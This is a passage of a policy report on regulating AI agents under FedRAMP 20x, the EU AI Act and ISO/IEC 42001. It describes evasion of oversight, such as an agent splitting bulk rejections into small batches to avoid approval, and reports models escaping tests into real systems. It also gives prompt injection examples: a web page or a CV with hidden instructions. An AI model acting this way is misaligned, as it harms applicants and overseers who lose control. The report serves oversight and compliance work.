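An agency has limited freedom to demand more from the vendor, because the law presumes that a certification is adequate. In a May 2026 preview of the rules, FedRAMP barred agencies from adding security requirements unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need. Agencies may still ask questions. Under that wording, an agency could ask a vendor for its prompt injection test results, but it would probably need a formal finding before making such a test a condition of use.

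### From written plans to measured outcomes

Under the older process, called Rev5 after the fifth revision of SP 800-53, a provider wrote a System Security Plan describing how it met each control. Such a plan can still describe a control as working after it has stopped. FedRAMP 20x, which began as a pilot in 2025, instead requires providers to show measurable evidence of security outcomes called Key Security Indicators. The provider keeps this evidence in a Security Decision Record, with one version for people and another for software.

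The Consolidated Rules for 2026, released in June, opened 20x to all cloud providers and changed Rev5. Providers now mostly choose and justify their own security methods, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* (2026). The rules also replaced the Low, Moderate and High impact levels with four classes. The table combines requirements from FedRAMP's certification rules (2026) and its *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026).

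| 20x class | Earlier level | Independent assessment less than three months old | Automated checks for each indicator | How often the provider checks its machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None; new entry level | Optional | Optional | Monthly, recommended |
| B | Low | Required | At least one, recommended | Every 7 days |
| C | Moderate | Required | At least two, required | Every 3 days |
| D | High | Required | At least four, required | Not yet set |

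A Class A applicant can rely on a SOC 2 Type 2 report from the past year and must address only 7 of the 46 indicators. Those seven include account management and the logging of changes, but not the indicator on how non-user accounts, such as an agent's, prove their identity. The SOC 2 report may not cover the vendor's agent.

Several deadlines follow from the new rules, according to Crowell & Moring and FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026).

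| Date | Effect on vendors |
|---|---|
| 3 August 2026 | Applications open for 20x Class A |
| 31 August 2026 | Applications open for 20x Classes B and C |
| 7 December 2026 | New vulnerability rules become mandatory for 20x and Rev5 |
| 1 January 2027 | The Consolidated Rules become mandatory for everyone, with grace periods for some parts |
| 11 June 2027 | FedRAMP stops accepting new Rev5 applications |
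| 1 February 2028 | The last grace periods end, and services that don't comply lose certification |
| 31 December 2028 | Existing Rev5 certifications are due to end |

### Two indicators applied to an agent

Suppose a vendor sells agencies a version of the document agent and applies for Class C. Two indicators in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) are especially relevant. KSI-IAM-JIT requires the provider to give every account, including non-user accounts, only the access its role needs, and only when needed. KSI-CMT-LMC requires the provider to log and monitor modifications to the service. FedRAMP lets the vendor choose its own measures, so the checks and metrics in this table are illustrations.

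| | KSI-IAM-JIT: access | KSI-CMT-LMC: changes |
|---|---|---|
| Related SP 800-53 controls | About 50, including AC-6 (least privilege) and AU-10 (non-repudiation) | Nine, including CM-3 (change control) and AU-2 (event logging) |
| First automated check | Compare each agent's permissions with the approved list | Compare the running code, model and instructions with the change log |
| Second automated check | Have a test agent request a folder after its task has ended, and confirm the refusal | Make a harmless unlogged change and confirm that an alert follows |
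| Daily metric | Share of agents with access left over from finished tasks | Number of changes missing from the log |
| Assessor's work | Read the code behind both checks and repeat the refused request | Read the code and trace a recent change from request to release |

For each indicator, the vendor has to explain its measures and show that they exist and work. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) also requires Class C vendors to supply a 30-day summary of each metric, a summary covering up to a year, and all available daily figures for that longer period. An agency could see from the daily figures, but not from a written plan, that an agent kept excess access for most of March and lost it a week before the assessment.

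The assessor both verifies and validates the vendor's evidence. In the firewall example from FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), the assessor verifies that the vendor has set a rule to block certain traffic and validates that the firewall blocks it. Assessors must examine the measures at a technical level, including the code where appropriate, and may not rely on documents or screenshots alone. In Class C, they must cover every indicator at least once a year.

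The related controls in the table are less demanding than they may look, because a 20x vendor documents each indicator, whereas a Rev5 vendor must document each control in its baseline. On 13 October 2026 FedRAMP added AC-6(8), which keeps an agent within its user's privileges, to the controls related to KSI-IAM-JIT. The indicator's wording did not change, so two assessors could disagree about whether a vendor must prove that its agent stays within those privileges. The indicators also contain no thresholds, so if a vendor reported that 3% of its agents had leftover access, the assessor would have to judge whether that was acceptable.

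If the vendor replaces the agent's model, KSI-CMT-LMC calls for a record of the replacement. Another indicator, KSI-CMT-VTD, calls for automated testing of changes during deployment but doesn't specify what to test. So the vendor could confirm that the new model runs on a patched and encrypted server without checking whether the agent still waits for approval before sending an email.

Agencies might not hear about the new model in advance either. In *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains that vendors sort significant changes into three categories. They must announce a "transformative" change, which has substantial potential security risks, 30 business days before starting it. They can report an "adaptive" change up to ten business days after finishing it, and they don't have to report routine recurring changes. Because vendors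 classify their own changes, a vendor could treat a new model as adaptive and tell agencies only after they had been using it for two weeks.

### The 2025 fast track for AI services

FedRAMP began giving some AI services priority on 18 August 2025, before it opened 20x to everyone. The fast track was for conversational AI that federal employees would use routinely. FedRAMP (2025) set five criteria:

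- **Enterprise features:** The service had to offer single sign-on, automatic creation and removal of accounts, access based on each user's role, and real-time analytics.
- **Data separation:** The vendor had to guarantee that model information derived from training on a customer's data would stay in that customer's environment unless the customer agreed otherwise.
- **Demand:** At least five major agencies had to want the service, or the government's Chief Information Officers Council had to recommend it.
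- **Purchasing:** Agencies had to be able to buy it through GSA's main purchasing schedule.
- **Readiness:** The vendor had to be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance.

Accepted vendors still had to meet the pilot's security requirements, but they could apply outside the normal submission window. They also received help before and after approval, including with encouraging adoption. OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list.

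The criteria suited chatbots better than agents. Role-based access limits which employees can use a service and what they can do in it, but an agent also needs limits on its own actions. The data criterion deals with leaks through training and would not stop an agent from emailing a confidential file to the wrong person. None of the criteria covers how accurately the AI answers or how often it follows an attacker's instructions.

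### Perplexity's Class C certification

Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, became the first company to earn a Class C certification under the full 2026 rules. Will (2026) reported this in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* on 3 November, about two months after applications opened. The certificate covers Perplexity's enterprise product and its API platform, which lets other software use the service. The first agencies with access are the Department of Agriculture and GSA, which runs FedRAMP.

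Will's totals for early November show how many other products were certified or waiting. They cover all kinds of cloud software, so the number of AI products is smaller.

| 20x status | Products | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full Class A | 7 | None named |
| Full Class C | 1 | Perplexity |
| Pilot Class B | 12 | Google's Gemini for Government |
| Pilot Class C | About 14 | OpenAI's ChatGPT |
| In process | Nearly 100 | Products from Anthropic and Cisco |

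Pilot certificates came from an earlier version of the process. Edwards (2026) reported in July, in *Vanta's Cloud Offering Achieves FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification*, that Vanta had received a Class C certificate for a compliance product it calls an "agentic trust platform". That was more than a month before Class C applications opened under the full rules. Since 21 October, FedRAMP (2026) has marked pilot certificates in its public Marketplace so buyers can identify them.

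### Model behaviour and prompt injection

Neither the 46 indicators nor FedRAMP's rules on evidence, assessments and vulnerability response mention a model's behaviour, prompt injection or an agent's choice of actions. A service can therefore earn Class C without anyone measuring how often its model gives false answers, follows hidden instructions or picks the wrong tool.

Perplexity's product searches the live web, so it reads pages written by strangers, and one of those pages could contain instructions for the model. FedRAMP's indicators would help limit the damage if the model followed them. The access indicator restricts what the service's accounts can reach, and another restricts network traffic. But a search service has to fetch web pages, so a malicious page can arrive through a connection that the provider permits.

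FedRAMP's vulnerability rules are the best basis for a prompt injection test. FedRAMP defines vulnerability detection as every effort to find weaknesses, explicitly not only conventional scanning. *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) also requires providers to determine whether a harmful payload from the internet could reach a flaw. A web page with hidden instructions is a good example of such a payload.

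Suppose a Class C vendor discovers that such a page can make its agent email files to strangers. The vendor rates the potential harm to agencies on a scale that runs up to 5. If the flaw is reachable from the internet and likely to be exploited, FedRAMP recommends reducing a level 5 harm within two days and a level 4 harm within four. The vendor can do this without eliminating the flaw. For example, it could restrict the email tool to approved addresses, which would lower the harm even though the model might still follow the page's instructions. Allowing partial fixes suits prompt injection because NCSC expects no product to remove it completely.

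However, the rules don't require the vendor to look for this flaw. They call for "appropriate techniques" and give penetration testing as one example. An assessor could reasonably object if the vendor of a web-reading agent had never tested it with hidden instructions, but another assessor might accept ordinary security tests. Assessors in the second 20x pilot were already unsure how deep and broad their testing had to be, according to FedRAMP's review of that pilot (2026).

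The rules cover an agent's ordinary mistakes even less well. An agent with the correct permissions can delete the wrong record without any attacker or faulty login. A vendor that lists human approval of deletions among its security measures would have to show that the approval works, but it could leave approval off the list. The deletion might still be a reportable incident, because FedRAMP's definition includes harm to the integrity of federal customer data. The agent's bad advice probably would not be reportable unless it led to a change in that data.

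### The approval of Microsoft's GCC High

FedRAMP has also struggled to apply its requirements to conventional software. Dudley and Burke's (2026) ProPublica investigation, *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, describes FedRAMP's approval of GCC High, a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government work. The Justice Department approved the product for its own use in early 2020, and FedRAMP received the file that April.

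FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moved between servers and where Microsoft encrypted it. Microsoft said producing diagrams for every service was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with email. They never received enough detail even for email. After 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the process in October 2023.

A new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review in 2024 with a different team. That team reviewed only two of the product's many services and found fundamental problems, including with how quickly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities. In its summary, the team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP nevertheless approved GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks. The team had noted that a refusal would affect the agencies already using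 the product.

Microsoft had hired and paid the outside assessors, first Coalfire and then Kratos. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that both firms privately admitted they could not get the information they needed. Kratos denied that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet. FedRAMP placed Kratos on a corrective action plan, which Kratos disputed.

Microsoft told ProPublica that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams and that Microsoft had supplied the information in other ways. In a public reply, *Built on Trust*, Lorimer (2026) called the reporting flawed and said the approval followed a "comprehensive and exhaustive technical review" by agencies, assessors and FedRAMP. That description is hard to reconcile with the fact that the final FedRAMP team examined two services, even if the Justice Department and the assessors looked at more.

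GSA, responding for FedRAMP, said that auditors who meet professional standards have no inherent conflict of interest when the vendor pays them, and that assessors should report problems as formal findings. It also said that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. That makes the agencies' own reviews more important, but Dudley and Burke found that agencies often lack the staff to do them. FedRAMP points to a March 2026 report by federal inspectors general that describes many agency failures in overseeing cloud services.

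### Whether 20x fixes these faults

The new process deals best with the dispute over documents. A vendor must now supply evidence in a defined format, and the assessor must inspect the working system. If a vendor could not show how it encrypts data, the gap would appear under a specific indicator. But a vendor that has no measure for an indicator may instead explain why and describe the risk to customers, so FedRAMP could still certify a service with serious gaps, though agencies would at least be able to see them.

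Vendors still choose and pay their assessors, and FedRAMP performs assessments itself only in what it calls "extremely rare" cases. The assessor's summary must now include failures and disputes, and the vendor must pass it on without changing its meaning. This helps assessors who are willing to criticise a client openly, but does little about those who would only do so in private, as Coalfire and Kratos reportedly did.

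20x also lets a vendor apply without an agency sponsor, so FedRAMP can review a product before any agency depends on it. But agencies have begun to depend on some products with pilot certificates. FedRAMP wrote in a blog post, quoted by Will, that these products "have already seen wide-scale usage across government". If one of these products did badly in a full assessment, FedRAMP would face the same pressure it faced over GCC High.

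FedRAMP has not yet applied 20x at GCC High's level either. GCC High has a High authorisation, which corresponds to Class D, and FedRAMP only published proposed requirements for a Class D pilot in October 2026. Products like GCC High can stay on the older Rev5 path until existing Rev5 certifications end.

They cannot avoid the new vulnerability rules, which address one of the problems reviewers found in GCC High. FedRAMP moved the date the rules become mandatory from June 2027 to 7 December 2026 after the cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to fix dangerous flaws faster, as a June notice from FedRAMP (2026) explains. Waterman has said that companies unable to fix such flaws quickly should not be allowed to sell to agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026).

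The repair times themselves are recommendations. Coalfire's *FedRAMP NTC-0014 New Rules New Expectations for Cloud Service Providers* describes some critics' concern that vendors will concentrate on automation and reporting without becoming more secure. Enforcement will depend on what FedRAMP does after 7 March 2027, when it has promised to revoke the certification of any service that does not follow the rules. It may then have to choose between revoking the certification of a product that many agencies rely on and making another exception.

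## The EU AI Act applied to agents

The EU AI Act is mandatory for any vendor that sells an agent in the European Union, whereas FedRAMP matters only to vendors that sell to US agencies. The Act also covers companies that use AI systems in their own work, and firms outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output. A large company that engages in a prohibited practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3%.

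### How the Act covers agents

The Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, two existing definitions cover them. An AI system is a machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, such as a large language model. An agent is normally an AI system that contains at least one such model.

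*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that agents satisfy every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. A lawyer could still object that the definition concerns outputs, while agents take actions. MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reports that the Commission's early statements prompted questions about whether agents always qualify. The security company Netskope's *Agents and the EU Act* says that a lawmaker was later told at a hearing that agents are covered, but got no ruling on whether an action counts as an output. The doubt probably matters little in practice, because when the document agent chooses to email a file, it makes a decision that affects a virtual environment.

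Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. They say its internal workings matter very little, because most agents share the same basic design.

### Invoices and job applications

Two of the agents they discuss show the difference. One reads invoices, checks them against purchase orders, sends them for approval and triggers payment. The other reads CVs, ranks the candidates, schedules interviews and drafts rejections. Both extract facts from documents, compare them with a list of requirements and act on the result.

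| Question | Invoice agent | Recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Does it do something the Act prohibits? | Very unlikely | Not by ranking CVs, but probably if it infers candidates' emotions from video interviews |
| Is its intended use high-risk? | No, unless it also does something like judging individuals' creditworthiness | Yes |
| Does it deal directly with people? | Only if it does something like emailing suppliers about missing invoices | Yes, if it writes to or chats with candidates |
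| Main duties | Transparency, or none of these | High-risk duties and transparency |

The prohibited practices include harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring and, with limited exceptions, recognising emotions at work or school. AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, advises companies to check for these before any other classification work. The transparency duty requires providers to design agents so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

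Under the EU AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of how it is used. An AI safety component in a medical device that needs an outside assessment, for instance, is high-risk because of the product. Office agents are more likely to qualify through one of the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure.

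Article 6(3) exempts a system on that list if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. An agent that only books interview slots might qualify. According to the compliance software company Secure Privacy, systems that profile people cannot use the exemption. Profiling includes using personal data to assess how well somebody is likely to perform at work, so an agent that ranks candidates almost certainly would not qualify. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

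The Commission published draft guidance on these rules in May 2026. Under the draft, a vendor can't avoid high-risk status by having a person make the final decision, since human involvement doesn't change what the system is for, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. The test for recruitment tools is whether they materially influence the decision, according to *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026). The vendor also can't avoid high-risk status by dividing the work between one agent that extracts qualifications, another that scores them and a third that sorts the scores, because the draft treats components that jointly influence such a decision as one system, according to Secure Privacy.

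### Duties on the underlying model

If a start-up builds the recruitment agent on another company's model, the Act regulates the model and the agent separately. The model's provider must document the model, give the start-up the information it needs to build the agent, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents, and test the model, including with simulated attacks. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate other models. The Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in that choice.

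An employer would learn little about the recruitment agent from these duties. The model's developer might test thoroughly for loss of control and never discover that the start-up's instructions lead the agent to penalise applicants with career gaps.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. Its preamble attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up the national bodies that would supervise and assess AI systems.

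| Date | Duties that start to apply | Changed by the Omnibus? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original prohibitions; measures on staff AI literacy | Literacy duty softened |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models | No |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties; enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models | No |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that create non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August | New bans; four more months for older systems to mark content |
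| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses in Annex III, including recruitment | Moved from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Moved from 2 August 2027 |

The rules in the first four rows already apply. A company using a recruitment agent today must obey the prohibitions, tell candidates they are dealing with AI if that isn't obvious, and follow data protection and discrimination law. It has no high-risk duties under the Act until December 2027.

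Some agents will have longer to comply. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only after its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This rule suits a machine that stays the same for ten years much better than it suits an agent. Developers retire model versions quickly, so an agent's provider will soon have to replace the model and decide whether that changes the design significantly. Providers have an incentive to decide that it doesn't, because a significant change would trigger the duties.

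### Provider and deployer duties

The table shows how the amended Act divides the main high-risk duties between the vendor of a recruitment agent and an employer that uses it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the full amended text.

| Duty | Vendor (provider) | Employer (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, test against thresholds set in advance and keep doing so after release | Monitor the agent; suspend it and alert the vendor and the authorities if it presents a risk |
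| Data | Check that training and test data are relevant and representative, and look for bias | Ensure that the input it controls is relevant and representative |
| Documentation | Write a technical file and instructions for use | Follow the instructions; tell candidates that the system is involved in decisions about them |
| Logging | Build in automatic logs; keep those it holds for at least six months | Keep the logs it holds for at least six months |
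| Human oversight | Make it possible for people to understand, override and stop the agent | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
| Accuracy and security | State how accurate the agent is and protect it against errors and attacks | Use it within the stated limits |
| Serious incidents | Report to the authorities, normally within 15 days | Inform the vendor immediately, then the authorities |

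Risk management begins with identifying specific ways the agent could cause harm. The agent might rank parents lower because of career breaks, or an applicant might hide an instruction in a CV to rank it first. To test for the career-break problem, the vendor could submit 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in a two-year break and require both CVs to get the same score in at least 99% of pairs. The Act requires a threshold but leaves the figure to the vendor, so another vendor could choose 90%.

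The data duty is hard to meet for vendors that didn't train the model. They can examine their own test data and any data they used to adapt the model, but have to ask its developer about the rest. Checking for ethnic bias can also require data on candidates' ethnicity, which data protection law restricts. The Omnibus now allows deployers as well as providers to process such data for this purpose, under strict conditions.

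The Act requires logs of events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, but for most systems it doesn't list the fields to record. A useful log for this agent would contain the CV it read, the model and instruction versions, the score, any tool calls, and the human reviewer's name and decision. The six-month minimum for keeping logs can also be too short. If a candidate complains after eight months, both companies may have lawfully deleted the records that would explain the rejection, unless another law required longer retention.

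For security, Nannini and colleagues, like IMDA, emphasise limits enforced by software outside the generative model. For example, the recruitment agent's credentials should not give it access to salary files.

A serious incident includes a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, even if no one is physically injured, so a vendor might have to report that its agent had systematically rejected women. If someone dies, the reporting deadline shortens to ten days. Under NIST's guidance on agent incidents, by contrast, operators choose whether to report.

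Before selling the agent, the vendor must complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration of compliance, attach the CE mark and register the agent. No outside body takes part in assessing recruitment systems, because biometric systems are the only Annex III uses that can require one. The CE mark on a recruitment agent therefore means that the vendor has assessed its own product. Such an assessment gets the lowest or second-lowest grade on the independence scale that Ghanem and Al-Bander propose. Regulators can demand the vendor's file later, but a customer that wants an independent opinion before buying must arrange one itself.

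### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The law firm with the document agent could quite easily become the provider of a high-risk system. It bought the agent to summarise case files, which is not a high-risk use. But its personnel department might then give the agent access to a folder of trainee applications and ask it for the best twenty. If that changes the agent's intended purpose, the firm becomes the provider, and once the rules apply it will need a technical file, a risk management system and a conformity assessment for software it didn't write.

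Under the Omnibus, the original vendor must give such a firm enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. A vendor that refuses can be fined. But the vendor owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, as most cautious vendors presumably will. Article 25 separately requires a written agreement on technical assistance between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but a vendor that has ruled out high-risk use is unlikely to sign one.

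It is not yet clear how small an action can count as changing an agent's intended purpose under Article 25. With older software, somebody would have had to reprogram the product, whereas an employee can redirect an agent with one sentence. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the article. Until they appear, the firm's safest course is to deny the agent access to the applications folder. An auditor could check this by asking the agent to rank the applicants.

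### Agents without a fixed purpose

The Act's classification depends on a system's intended purpose, but many vendors sell agents for office work in general. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a vendor's materials present an agent as broadly useful and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. An exclusion that appears only in the terms of service would not help a vendor whose advertising shows the agent choosing between job applicants.

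The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says this effectively presumes that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that the presumption may be hard to rebut. Many vendors explicitly promote their products for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions.

A vendor's marketing can therefore determine whether the vendor or the employer has the provider's obligations, so an auditor needs to read it as well as the technical file. If the vendor advertises the agent for ranking CVs, the vendor is the provider of a high-risk system and the employer is only a deployer. An employer that uses the agent for recruitment is likely to become the provider if the vendor has ruled out that use in all its materials.

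The Commission's position prevents vendors from profiting from uses that they disclaim in small print. But the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and treats foreseeable use outside that purpose as misuse. Treating a use as intended because the provider didn't mention it blurs this distinction. It could also oblige the vendor of a general agent to assess it for recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams, even if the vendor never had these uses in mind. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

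### Behaviour that changes after the assessment

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

The recruitment vendor could state in its assessment that it will replace the model when the developer retires it. It might require each new version to agree with experienced recruiters on at least 90% of 2,000 test applications, without widening the gap between men's and women's scores. Switching to a model that passes is then a planned change. If a new model agrees only 85% of the time, switching to it would fall outside the plan, so the vendor must either reject it or assess the agent again.

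This works when the replacement happens at an identifiable time, but less well if the agent stores recruiters' corrections in its memory and uses them in later rankings. Each correction is trivial, but after six months the agent may favour candidates from three universities, and nobody can identify the day it changed. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements.

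That conclusion does not rule out agents whose behaviour changes in ways the provider can follow. The vendor could repeat the 2,000 applications every week on the running agent, with its accumulated memory, and save a copy of the memory each time. If the rankings shifted, it could find the week in which that happened and restore the earlier copy. A change inside somebody else's model is harder to trace, because the vendor usually can't verify which version it is being served. The vendor might detect the shift but be unable to explain it. How much explanation the Act requires is an open question.

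### Oversight at machine speed

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be aware of automation bias. Oversight measures must fit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. For most systems, the Act does not require a person to approve each action.

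The Act leaves room for fast agents, but an employer still has to show that its oversight has some effect. Suppose an agent ranks 5,000 applications in an hour. A recruiter who spent three minutes on each would need 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. If the employer gives that recruiter one afternoon and an "approve all" button, the recruiter formally makes the decisions but checks almost none of them. A stop button doesn't help much either, because it can't recall rejections the agent has already sent.

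The employer could instead separate actions by how easily it can reverse them. The agent might invite candidates to interview on its own but hold every rejection for two days, while recruiters read a random sample of 200 and all the cases near the cut-off. If the recruiters disagree with more than a set share, no rejections are sent. Ordinary software can enforce such limits, as can the runtime policy engines that some vendors sell as compliance tools.

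Reviewing only a sample of decisions may still not meet the requirements of data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect someone. A rejected applicant whose CV no recruiter read could argue that the rejection was such a decision. An employer might therefore satisfy the AI Act's oversight duty for the system as a whole and still breach the GDPR in an individual case.

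Nannini and colleagues also warn that agents trained by reinforcement learning may evade oversight. This training rewards a model for results, so if pausing for approval makes it less likely to finish a task, the model could learn to choose actions that don't trigger the pause. For example, an agent that must get approval for bulk rejections might send them in small batches. Reviewers who saw only the approval requests would miss this, so they also need a log of the actions the agent took without asking.

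### Whether the Act is adequate

Nannini and colleagues defend the Act's basic design, arguing that a legal category for agents would quickly become outdated and that a definition based on function already covers them. They say a provider should first make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects, then use it to determine which laws apply. An auditor could compare this inventory with the agent's credentials and logs. The method suits the invoice agent, which has few tools. But nobody can list in advance every action of an agent with a web browser and a general job description, so its inventory would have to describe limits instead.

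Nannini and colleagues also acknowledge critics who think the Act assumes discrete products, stable risks and fixed roles, assumptions that agents don't fit. The Future Society, a think tank they cite, concluded that the coming technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Nannini and colleagues reply that legal scholars have mostly overlooked the detailed compliance rules, which at least partly address many of these problems. But the rules are still incomplete. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

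The Commission is more confident. After several companies' models escaped from tests and entered real systems, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission says the duties on advanced models begin with the main training run and last until the models are retired. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the legal powers exist but wants the Commission's AI Office to have more money, expertise and political support.

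Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that it is less clear how the Act applies to unreleased models. The Act is product legislation and relies on concepts such as placing something on the market, but a model in a laboratory can break into a company's server before anyone has sold it. This gap is serious for AI developers, but it matters less for the agents that enterprises buy, because those are already on the market or in use.

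The unit that evaluates models under the EU AI Act had 36 staff when its new powers took effect in August, according to Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Soares reports that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, which distributes software packages. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

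The Omnibus expands the AI Office's role. With some exceptions, the Office now supervises agents built on a model developed by their provider or another company in the same group. National authorities supervise most other agents and most companies that deploy agents. If OpenAI sold a recruitment agent built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it, but a national authority would supervise a start-up's nearly identical agent built on the same model. Each regulator would have to decide for itself what counts as effective oversight or a substantial modification.

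## ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standards: how committees write vendor requirements

The AI Act requires the vendor of a recruitment agent to manage risks, keep logs and make the agent accurate, but leaves many of the details to technical standards. Committees of company experts, consultants, academics and campaigners write these standards. A vendor can already get a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international AI standard, but the certificate does not bring the legal benefit that the Act attaches to certain European standards.

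### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

ISO and IEC, two international bodies whose members are national standards organisations, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), it was the first international standard to set requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and processes an organisation uses to manage its AI. A certificate attests that an organisation runs such a system within a stated scope, such as "development of recruitment software". Like an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, it typically lasts three years, with an audit visit each year.

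The standard also lists 38 controls, and each organisation selects those it needs. Clause 6.1 requires a risk assessment and, for systems that could seriously affect people or society, an assessment of that impact. The table gives examples of the evidence an auditor could collect under this clause from the recruitment agent's vendor.

| Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A method for assessing AI risks | The written method; an interview with an employee who uses it |
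| An assessment that follows the method | A dated entry noting that the agent may penalise career breaks, with a risk rating and a named owner |
| An assessment of the effects on people | A document on what happens to good applicants whom the agent ranks low |
| A plan for dealing with the risk | The controls the vendor chose, its reasons for leaving others out, and its test results |

Independent certification firms issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, check that these firms are competent and impartial, so ISO, unlike AIUC, doesn't accredit the firms that audit against its standard. The accreditation bodies apply a general standard for certifiers of management systems and, since 2025, another for AI, ISO/IEC 42006. But the vendor still chooses and pays the certifier. Unaccredited firms can also sell certificates,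 so a buyer should look for the accreditation body's mark.

### How a certified company can ship a bad agent

Suppose the vendor's own test finds that the agent gives 8% of applicants a lower score because of a two-year career break. Management reads the result, decides that the risk is tolerable and schedules another review in a year. An auditor can confirm each step and conclude that the vendor followed its method. Dhiman points out that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law, so the standard gives the auditor no figure at which the agent fails.

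The agent may also fall outside the certificate's scope if the certificate covers only the vendor's older analytics product. Even within the scope, an auditor with a few days on site reads the files of only some systems. If the vendor changes the model a month after the yearly visit, eleven months may pass before an auditor sees the paperwork for the change.

The certificate still has some value to a buyer. A vendor with no process for assessing risk might never have tested for career breaks, and nobody there would have been responsible for the result. A buyer can reasonably ask a certified vendor for the risk assessment and test results behind the certificate, because the vendor should have them.

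### From the Commission's request to a presumption of conformity

Since 1985, the EU has usually limited its product laws to essential requirements and left the technical details to European standards. A harmonised standard is a European standard that recognised standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. It takes legal effect only once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The Commission explained how a standard comes to be cited in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. EN 18286, on quality management, is the first standard to be cited under the AI Act.

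1. **Request:** The Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for AI standards in 2023 and amended the request in 2025.
2. **Drafting:** A working group of the bodies' joint committee on AI, JTC 21, wrote the text. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings and comment on drafts, but they don't vote or write.
3. **Public enquiry:** National standards bodies circulate a draft, and anyone may comment on it.
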